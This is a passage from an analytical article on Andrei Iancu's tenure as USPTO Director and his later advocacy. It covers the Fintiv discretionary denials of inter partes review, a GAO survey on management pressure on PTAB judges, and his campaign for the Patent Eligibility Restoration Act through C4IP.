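| 28 October 2019 | Apple files its petition |
| 7 November 2019 | The court holds a hearing on the meaning of the claims and sets a trial for 16 November 2020 |
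| 23 April 2020 | The court moves the trial to 8 March 2021 during the pandemic |
| 13 May 2020 | The board decides whether to open a review |
| 8 March 2021 | Scheduled trial |
| May 2021 | Deadline for the board's final decision, if it opens a review |

The board refused Apple's request. Judge Horner (2020), in *Apple Inc. v. Fintiv, Inc*, wrote for the panel that two facts weighed somewhat against Apple: the trial was set for two months before the board's deadline, and the Texas court had already done substantial work, including a 34-page order on the meaning of seven terms. Apple was the defendant in Texas and was attacking the same claims there with the same earlier publications. The panel treated the first factor as neutral because neither company had asked the court for a pause. It also looked briefly at the merits and found weaknesses in Apple's arguments against two of the three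 main claims.

Apple had petitioned about two months before its legal deadline and ten days before the court set a trial date. Horner acknowledged that the policy might force challengers to act sooner than the statute requires, but said Congress had also given the Director discretion to refuse review. The board never decided whether Fintiv's patent was valid.

A challenger could reduce the risk of refusal by giving up some of its arguments in court. In July 2020 the office publicised the *Sand Revolution* decision, in which the board opened a review after the challenger promised not to use the same grounds at trial. In *Sotera Wireless*, which the office made precedential on 17 December 2020, the challenger made a broader promise, giving up in court every ground that it had raised or could reasonably have raised in an IPR.

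### How often the board refused

For the USPTO's *Parallel Litigation Study* (2022), the office went through three years of decisions on whether to open a review. It covered IPRs and two less common kinds of challenge, and it counted a refusal if a parallel lawsuit was at least one of the reasons. Adding up its quarterly figures gives these totals for the cases in which panels analysed the issue:

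| Period | Refused | Opened anyway | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 103 | 10% |
| 2020 | 90 | 166 | 35% |
| January–March 2021 | 47 | 79 | 37% |
| April–December 2021 | 44 | 213 | 17% |

Iancu left office three weeks into the quarter with the most refusals, but the panels were applying precedents from his term. In the last quarter of 2020, refusals peaked at 11% of all petitions that reached this stage, including those in which nobody raised a lawsuit. More refusals involved lawsuits in the Eastern District of Texas, where TiVo had sued EchoStar, than in any other court. These figures leave out any companies that never petitioned because they expected a refusal.

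Unified Patents' *PTAB Discretionary Denials Up 60%+ in 2020* (2021) gives a slightly lower count of 85 refusals under the two precedents in 2020, up from 6 in 2019. Adding every other refusal that did not depend on the merits, such as those for repeated petitions, brings the 2020 total to 228, about a fifth of all decisions on whether to open a review. Unified Patents has an interest in the matter, since it files many petitions and its members include large technology companies, but its count for the two precedents is close to the office's.

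The board was already using section 314(a) more often to refuse reviews when Iancu took over. *The Recent Rise of Discretionary Denials at the Patent Trial and Appeal*, by the law firm Haug Partners, counted 5 such refusals in 2016, 15 in 2017, 45 in 2018 and 75 in 2019. Unified Patents found 167 in 2020, so the largest increase followed the *Fintiv* order.

### The dispute over refusals

Apple and other technology companies sued the office over the policy, in a case first filed as *Apple v. Iancu*. Apple had already raised its main objections before Horner's panel. It argued that the policy took away part of the year that Congress had given defendants, relied on trial dates that often move, and encouraged owners to sue in the fastest courts. It also argued that Congress had expected judges to pause their cases during the board's review.

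The panel replied that some courts have always been faster than others, and that it would take trial dates "at face value" unless there was strong evidence against them. This was a weak answer in 2020, because the trial in Apple's own case had already moved by almost four months. Unified Patents also reported that the trial in *NHK Spring*, the case on which the whole policy rested, never took place, so a defendant can lose the review because of a trial that is never held.

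Refusal can also harm people outside the lawsuit. If the defendant settles because it cannot afford a trial, a weak patent may remain in force, and its owner can assert it against other companies.

Defenders of the policy argue that a review is not worthwhile when a jury will decide the same question first, because both sides pay for two proceedings and the two bodies may contradict each other. Fink added that a defendant who petitions late in the lawsuit can impose unfair costs on the patent owner. Repeated challenges wear down small owners in particular, and Grassley himself had asked Iancu whether the office needed more rules against abusive petitions.

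If the trial judge pauses the lawsuit after the board opens a review, the review can replace the most expensive part of the dispute, and refusing it saves nobody money. If the judge carries on, the review mostly duplicates the trial. Fink noted that some judges wait for the board's decision before they consider a pause, so when the board refuses a review because a trial is coming, its refusal can cause that trial to go ahead. The *Sotera* promise is a better solution to duplication, because it keeps the cheaper review and removes the overlapping arguments from court.

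Iancu therefore seems to have only partly kept his promise to Grassley. The claim construction rule did not make IPR slower or more expensive. But the refusals closed IPR to some defendants who had met every statutory deadline, although the issue did not arise in most petitions.

### Pressure on the board's judges

In June 2021, Representatives Hank Johnson and Darrell Issa asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate how the board reached its decisions, according to IPWatchdog (2022). The GAO surveyed all 234 of the board's judges below executive management in January and February 2022, and 204 replied.

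Three-quarters of the board's judges said that oversight by Directors and the board's managers had affected their independence, though the most common answer was that the effect was small. In *Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, Wright (2022) told Congress that 24% of judges reported a large effect, 19% a moderate one, 32% a small one and 15% none, while the rest were unsure. Of the 142 judges who worked on challenges to granted patents, 67% had felt pressure to change some aspect of a decision because of "management review".

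In this process, managers read selected drafts before the board issued them. They gave judges a checklist of sensitive issues, including ones that mattered to the current Director, and could consult the Director about a draft. Judges could usually ignore the managers' comments, but if managers thought a draft departed from office policy, the judges might have to change it, and refusing could lower their performance ratings. Managers also told the GAO that in rare cases they had replaced a judge who disagreed with a decision or would not follow policy, and had told the parties the judge was "unavailable". The parties had no way of knowing that anyone outside the panel had influenced the result.

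Iancu told the Senate in June 2018 that a Director should not choose judges "to reach a pre-determined or desired outcome". The GAO's figures do not show whether he broke that principle. The GAO asked about "directors" in general, and the judges who answered had served ten years on average, under several directors. They answered a year after Iancu left and before his successor, Vidal, changed the procedures.

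Some of the evidence links management's oversight of board judges to Iancu's term. Management review began informally in 2017, before he arrived, but became written policy in 2019, and 59% of the judges who commented on the trend said oversight had grown during their time at the board. Judges also told the GAO that managers rarely influenced whether a patent was valid and concentrated on questions such as whether to open a review when a lawsuit was pending. According to GAO's *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022), their influence on those questions may have limited the number of reviews. The survey also asked about Iancu's eligibility guidance, which both board judges and examiners had to follow. Sixty judges thought it created tests that the case law did not support, 63 disagreed and 80 had no opinion.

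Patent Progress' *Newly Released GAO Report Shows Previous Leadership's Improper Influence on PTAB* (2023) read the GAO's final report as proof of how far Iancu went to favour companies that license patents instead of making products. That reading goes beyond the evidence, because the GAO did not separate his term from the others or examine which side benefited in particular cases.

A Director is responsible for the office's policy and has good reason to want consistent decisions from more than 200 judges. The stronger criticism concerns secrecy. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court gave the Director power to review the board's final decisions. Its main opinion objected to methods that left the parties with neither an impartial panel nor an official who openly took responsibility. In May 2022 Vidal made management review optional and ended the Director's involvement in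 decisions before the board issued them. The office made these limits a regulation in June 2024.

### Refusals after Iancu

Vidal kept the *Fintiv* factors but narrowed them in a June 2022 memorandum. The board could no longer refuse a review over a parallel lawsuit if the challenger presented compelling evidence that a claim was invalid, or if it made a *Sotera* promise. The board also could not refuse a review over a case at the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports, because the commission cannot cancel a patent. Vidal also told judges that a trial date earlier than the board's deadline did not always favour refusal, since such dates are unreliable.

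The *Sotera* precedent, from Iancu's last weeks in office, probably did more than Vidal's memorandum to reduce the refusals that his earlier precedents had produced. By the office's count, refusals under those precedents fell from 47 in the first quarter of 2021 to 6 in the last, months before the memorandum. The USPTO's *PTAB Parallel Litigation Study* (2022) attributed most of that fall to challengers' promises. In early 2021 panels refused 29 of the 75 petitions in which they noted a promise of some kind, compared with 2 of 68 at the end of the year. Unified Patents' *Q3 PTAB Discretionary Denial Report* (2022), however, called the change "plainly Director-dependent" and linked it to the memorandum, having found only 13 refusals in the first nine months of 2022.

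In April 2023 the office invited comments on replacing the six factors with a clearer rule. It withdrew Vidal's limits in 2025 and proposed a new rule on refusals that October. But the board was still using the claim construction standard in 2024, and the PREVAIL Act, a bill then before Congress, would have written it into the statute so that no later Director could change it.

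## Private practice and patent advocacy since 2021

Iancu rejoined Irell & Manella as a partner on 1 April 2021, ten weeks after he left the patent office. That July the firm opened a Washington office with Iancu in charge. Kathleen O'Malley, who had just retired as a Federal Circuit judge, joined him there in April 2022. In July 2023 they both moved to Sullivan & Cromwell, a much larger firm, where he is still a partner.

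The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also lists Iancu as a senior adviser to its Renewing American Innovation project, which publishes reports and holds events on intellectual property and national security. In March 2025 he and three co-authors, including Walter Copan, a former head of the federal standards agency, published a report for the project on protecting intellectual property for national security, addressed to the new Trump administration.

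Iancu and David Kappos, who ran the patent office under President Barack Obama, co-chair the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights. According to a letter to Congress from C4IP (2026), its board includes O'Malley and another retired Federal Circuit judge, as well as a former chairman of the House Judiciary Committee and a former commerce secretary.

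Much of his public advocacy has been for the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA), a bill to rewrite section 101. He testified for it in the Senate in January 2024, October 2025 and July 2026.

### What PERA would change

PERA would abolish the courts' exceptions to section 101 and put a list of exclusions in the statute instead. Iancu (2026), in *Questions for the Record*, went through the current version for senators clause by clause. It excludes:

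- mathematical formulas claimed on their own
- processes that are substantially a matter of business, finance or economics, or of social life, culture or art
- processes that take place only in the human mind, or in nature without any human activity
- unmodified human genes
- unmodified natural materials

The first two exclusions would not apply if nobody could practically carry out the invention without a machine. Judges would also have to consider each claim as a whole, so they could no longer discount steps because they were routine. They would deal with routine steps when deciding whether the invention was new or obvious.

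Senator Thom Tillis introduced the bill in August 2022, and he and Senator Chris Coons reintroduced it in 2023 and May 2025. It was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee when Iancu testified there on 14 July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

In *Statement of Andrei Iancu* (2024), Iancu blamed the state of the law on four Supreme Court decisions. He said the current bill would discard the reasoning in all four but change the result in only one.

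| Decision | What the patent covered | Result under the current bill, according to Iancu |
|---|---|---|
| *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) | Hedging against changes in commodity prices | Still ineligible, as a financial process |
| *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) | Setting a drug's dose by measuring its breakdown products in the blood | Eligible, because people give the drug and take the measurement |
| *AMP v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) | Isolated human genes linked to cancer, and laboratory-made DNA based on them | Isolated genes still ineligible, laboratory-made DNA still eligible |
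| *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) | A computerised middleman for financial trades | Still ineligible, as a financial process |

The change to *Mayo* would make most diagnostic tests eligible for patents, probably including the fetal DNA test in *Ariosa v. Sequenom*. His old firm's client won that case because of the rule Iancu is asking Congress to abolish.

### The January 2024 hearing

After the hearing, Iancu predicted in *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla* (2024) that PERA would give consumers more products based on new computing and medical technology. He argued that small companies, which often make the breakthroughs, need patents to raise money. He also expected more precise genetic tests, more high-paying jobs, and in some cases lower prices as companies competed to make the same kind of product.

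He gave two examples of patents that PERA might have saved. In *American Axle v. Neapco* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that a method of making car driveshafts that vibrate less was ineligible for a patent because it applied Hooke's law, which relates force to stretch, although the claim never mentioned that law. In *Athena Diagnostics v. Mayo* (2019), the court rejected a patent on a test for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Before the inventors found the antibodies that the test detects, doctors could not diagnose about 20% of patients with the disease.

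*American Axle* is the better example of a confused rule, since every mechanical invention depends on physics. *Athena* shows that inventors of a valuable test can lose their patent, but they had already invented the test, so the case doesn't show how many tests are never developed. For evidence of that, Iancu relied on research into investment. A. Sasha Hoyt estimated that investment in American diagnostics was more than $9 billion lower than it would have been without *Mayo*. The figure depends on a guess about what investors would otherwise have done. Interviews by John Liddicoat and colleagues, which Iancu cited in 2026, are more direct evidence. Half the American university technology-transfer offices they spoke to had decided not to develop tests at all.

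Richard Blaylock, a lawyer for the genetic testing company Invitae, opposed the bill. According to IPWatchdog's *Witnesses Clash Over Potential Pros and Cons of PERA* (2024), he feared that laboratories would again need permission from patent owners to run a test. Coons asked him why the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure would not stop bad patents. Blaylock answered that researchers constantly discover links between genes and diseases, and that each link is new, not obvious and easy to describe, so a patent on using ordinary laboratory methods to look for it would meet every other legal requirement. He proposed treating natural phenomena as if they were already known, so that an inventor would need to add something new beyond the discovery.

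Iancu replied that this would amount to "basically eliminating the patent system", because all inventions adapt nature to human purposes. He said that finding a mutation that predicts cancer and building a test for it takes time and money, and is "the essence of invention".

Iancu and other supporters of the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) often say that an eligible invention must still meet the other requirements for a patent. Blaylock countered, rightly, that those requirements would not stop the patents he was worried about. But Iancu's point about cost is also valid. They disagree about whether a patent should reward someone for discovering a medical fact or only for inventing a new way to test for it. If it rewards the discovery, companies have more reason to search for such facts, but the first to find one can control who tests for it.

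The other opponent, David Jones, represented the High-Tech Inventors Alliance, a group of large technology companies. He argued that courts and examiners already applied section 101 more predictably than other parts of patent law, and that PERA would make almost any human activity eligible. He conceded that patents on diagnostics were very hard to get and that this was hurting research investment. Jones suggested either a narrow law for fields with a proven problem or a rule limiting patents to advances in technology. Iancu rejected both. He wrote that companies would have moved abroad or turned to secrecy by the time anyone had proved that a field needed patents. He also thought requiring an "advance" would again confuse eligibility with novelty.

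### Is the present law unpredictable?

Supporters of the current law now have better data than they had in 2024. Nikola Datzov and Jason Rantanen studied a decade of Federal Circuit decisions for the *Iowa Law Review* and found that the court upheld 87.8% of rulings that a patent was ineligible and 59.1% of rulings that it was eligible. When Coons asked about the study in July 2026, Iancu said it measured whether a ruling survives an appeal, not whether an inventor could have predicted the ruling. This is a fair reply, and according to him, Datzov and Rantanen acknowledge the limit.

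He then pointed out that the trial courts had found patents ineligible in 270 of the cases and eligible in only 22. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a defendant who fails to get a patent thrown out early usually cannot appeal until the lawsuit ends. They also fit badly with his complaint about uncertainty, since a law under which owners nearly always lose may be too harsh but is predictable. The same is true of diagnostics, where he quotes Judge Kimberly Moore's observation that the Federal Circuit had rejected every diagnostic claim since *Mayo*. Iancu's case for PERA is stronger as an argument that the courts exclude too much than as an argument that the law is uncertain.

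PERA would also create some uncertainty. When Padilla asked how long the courts would need to interpret its new terms, Iancu predicted "an immediate amount of certainty" and said that variation among examiners had fallen after his 2019 guidance. But examiners were following instructions from their own agency, while hundreds of judges would have to work out what "substantially" and "practically" mean. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Andrei Iancu* (2025), he said those words provide necessary flexibility.

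### Business methods and genes

In July 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Iancu how PERA would affect shops in Iowa. Iancu said it would protect them from owners of business-method patents, who had demanded money from small firms for everyday activities such as scanning documents to email, offering guest Wi-Fi and running an online shopping cart. He said the bill would exclude such patents, though that depends heavily on how the word "practically" in the bill is interpreted.

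It is hard to see how, because nobody can offer Wi-Fi or run an online shopping cart without a machine, and the bill makes an exception for processes that need one. Under another clause, adding a computer does not make a business method eligible, but by Iancu's description this covers only cases where the computer is unnecessary. Some of these patents might fail because the ideas were old or obvious, but a shopkeeper would then have to pay for a longer lawsuit. Iancu described eligibility as an inexpensive early defence, while complaining that large companies use it against smaller ones.

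He has supported two different rules on human genes. In 2024 Senator Peter Welch asked whether the bill would make isolated genes eligible again. Iancu replied that it probably would and that it would overrule part of *Myriad*. He added that an applicant would still have to show that the gene was new, although scientists had already published the whole human genome. The sponsors then changed the bill so that isolating a gene no longer counts as modifying it. Iancu welcomed the change and told senators that the new text "codifies *Myriad*".

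That is not certain, because purifying or enriching a gene would still count as modifying it. In his 2024 reply, Iancu had described *Myriad* as covering a gene that differed from the natural one only because it had been separated and purified. If that description was right, the new bill would allow some patents that the Supreme Court rejected. Other witnesses at the July 2026 hearing also thought the wording was unclear, and Iancu offered to look at alternatives.

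His position on drug prices has shifted too. In 2025 he argued that uncertain patent eligibility reduces the number of treatments and so raises prices. In 2026 he said that section 101 had rarely been an obstacle to patents on drugs, so PERA would hardly affect them. The later answer is more convincing, but it means that patients should not expect PERA to make existing kinds of drugs cheaper.

### AI and competition with China

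At the hearing on 8 October 2025, Iancu described a hypothetical AI invention, a way to train an intruder-detection network faster and with less memory bandwidth (Iancu, 2025, *Testimony of Andrei Iancu*). He said that courts often dismiss such work as data analysis on a computer, whereas under PERA a judge would ask only whether anyone could practically do it without a machine. He told Senator Eric Schmitt afterwards that courts and the patent office were wrong to compare a machine's output with human thought, because this ignored the engineering needed to build the machine.

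In the same testimony he said the office's 2024 guidance categorically excluded AI inventions. This was an exaggeration, since the guidance uses the questions he introduced in 2019 and its examples include an eligible claim on using a neural network to block malicious traffic.

Iancu had stronger evidence by 14 July 2026. A week earlier, in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, the Federal Circuit had rejected a method of guiding orthodontic treatment that uses deep learning to analyse pictures of the patient's teeth. Iancu wrote that such rulings were "approaching a categorical bar", though he accepted that current law does not exclude AI as such. Coons cited a new study by Amy Semet, who found that courts invalidate AI patents almost 30% more often than other patents, mainly on eligibility grounds. Iancu added that the gap remained when she compared AI patents only with other software patents.

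He warned that AI companies without reliable patents would keep their training methods, model designs and data pipelines secret, which would favour the largest companies. He cited a study of thousands of firms by Utku Acikalin and colleagues, which found that after *Alice*, large firms gained sales and profits, while small firms lost value and used about 32% more nondisclosure agreements. This is good evidence that weaker patents encourage secrecy. PERA might do less to reverse that secrecy in AI, though, because companies train models on private computers, where a patent owner can rarely see whether a rival is copying a method.

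His evidence on China is weaker. In 2025 he told senators that China led in 37 of 44 critical technologies, and in *Testimony of Andrei Iancu* (2026) he raised this to 66 of 74. Both figures come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers. They show that Chinese research is strong, but not that American patent law is the reason for China's lead. He also cited Chinese rules, in force since January 2026, that require examiners to give credit for an algorithm when it works together with an invention's technical features. These rules help AI applicants, but they concern obviousness rather than patent eligibility.

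He also argued that weakening patent rights had not brought factories back to the United States, because the country lost about five million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2017 as those rights weakened. Most of those losses came before 2010, when the Supreme Court decided the first of his four cases, so they don't show whether eligibility law helped or hurt manufacturing employment.

### The Council for Innovation Promotion

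C4IP campaigns for PERA and two related bills. The PREVAIL Act would limit inter partes review mainly to challengers whom the patent owner has sued or threatened, and would require stronger evidence to cancel a claim. The RESTORE Patent Rights Act would have courts presume that an owner who proves infringement should get an injunction against it. The Supreme Court made these injunctions harder to obtain in 2006.

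In a letter to a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, C4IP (2026) asked Congress to renew the patent office's power to set its own fees, preferably for seven or eight years. The office depends on fee income, and the power was due to expire that month. Frank Cullen, then C4IP's executive director, signed the letter. On 23 September the group repeated the request to a Senate subcommittee. It also supported the office's proposed rule on refusing inter partes reviews, which would extend the approach that began with Iancu's *Fintiv* precedent, and praised the office for asking courts to grant more injunctions.

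By then C4IP had a new president and chief executive, Coke Morgan Stewart, a former Deputy Director of the patent office. She started on 17 August (McDermott, 2026, *Coke Stewart Appointed to Lead C4IP Weeks after Abrupt USPTO Departure*). Stewart had been acting Director in early 2025, when the office withdrew Kathi Vidal's limits on refusing reviews. *Stewart exits USPTO as Squires pivots to AI, patent eligibility* (Robertson, 2026) reports that she left because the current Director, John Squires, wanted to concentrate on AI and eligibility, while she cared more about reforming the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and improving patent quality. Iancu remains co-chair and gave a keynote speech at a patent licensing conference in San Francisco on 8 October (C4IP, 2026).

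When Tillis asked in July 2026 who benefits from the present law, Iancu named large companies that want a cheap way to defeat patents. He advised senators to weigh the claim that the system works "against who is making it". Senators could apply the same test to Iancu, who is a partner in a law firm with a patent practice and co-chairs a group that campaigns for the bill. Kappos, the other co-chair, also testified for it in January 2024. Iancu states in his testimony that his views are his own, not those of his firm or its clients. Patent litigators can earn fees from either side, as his work for TiVo and Ariosa shows, so his profession alone does not explain his position.
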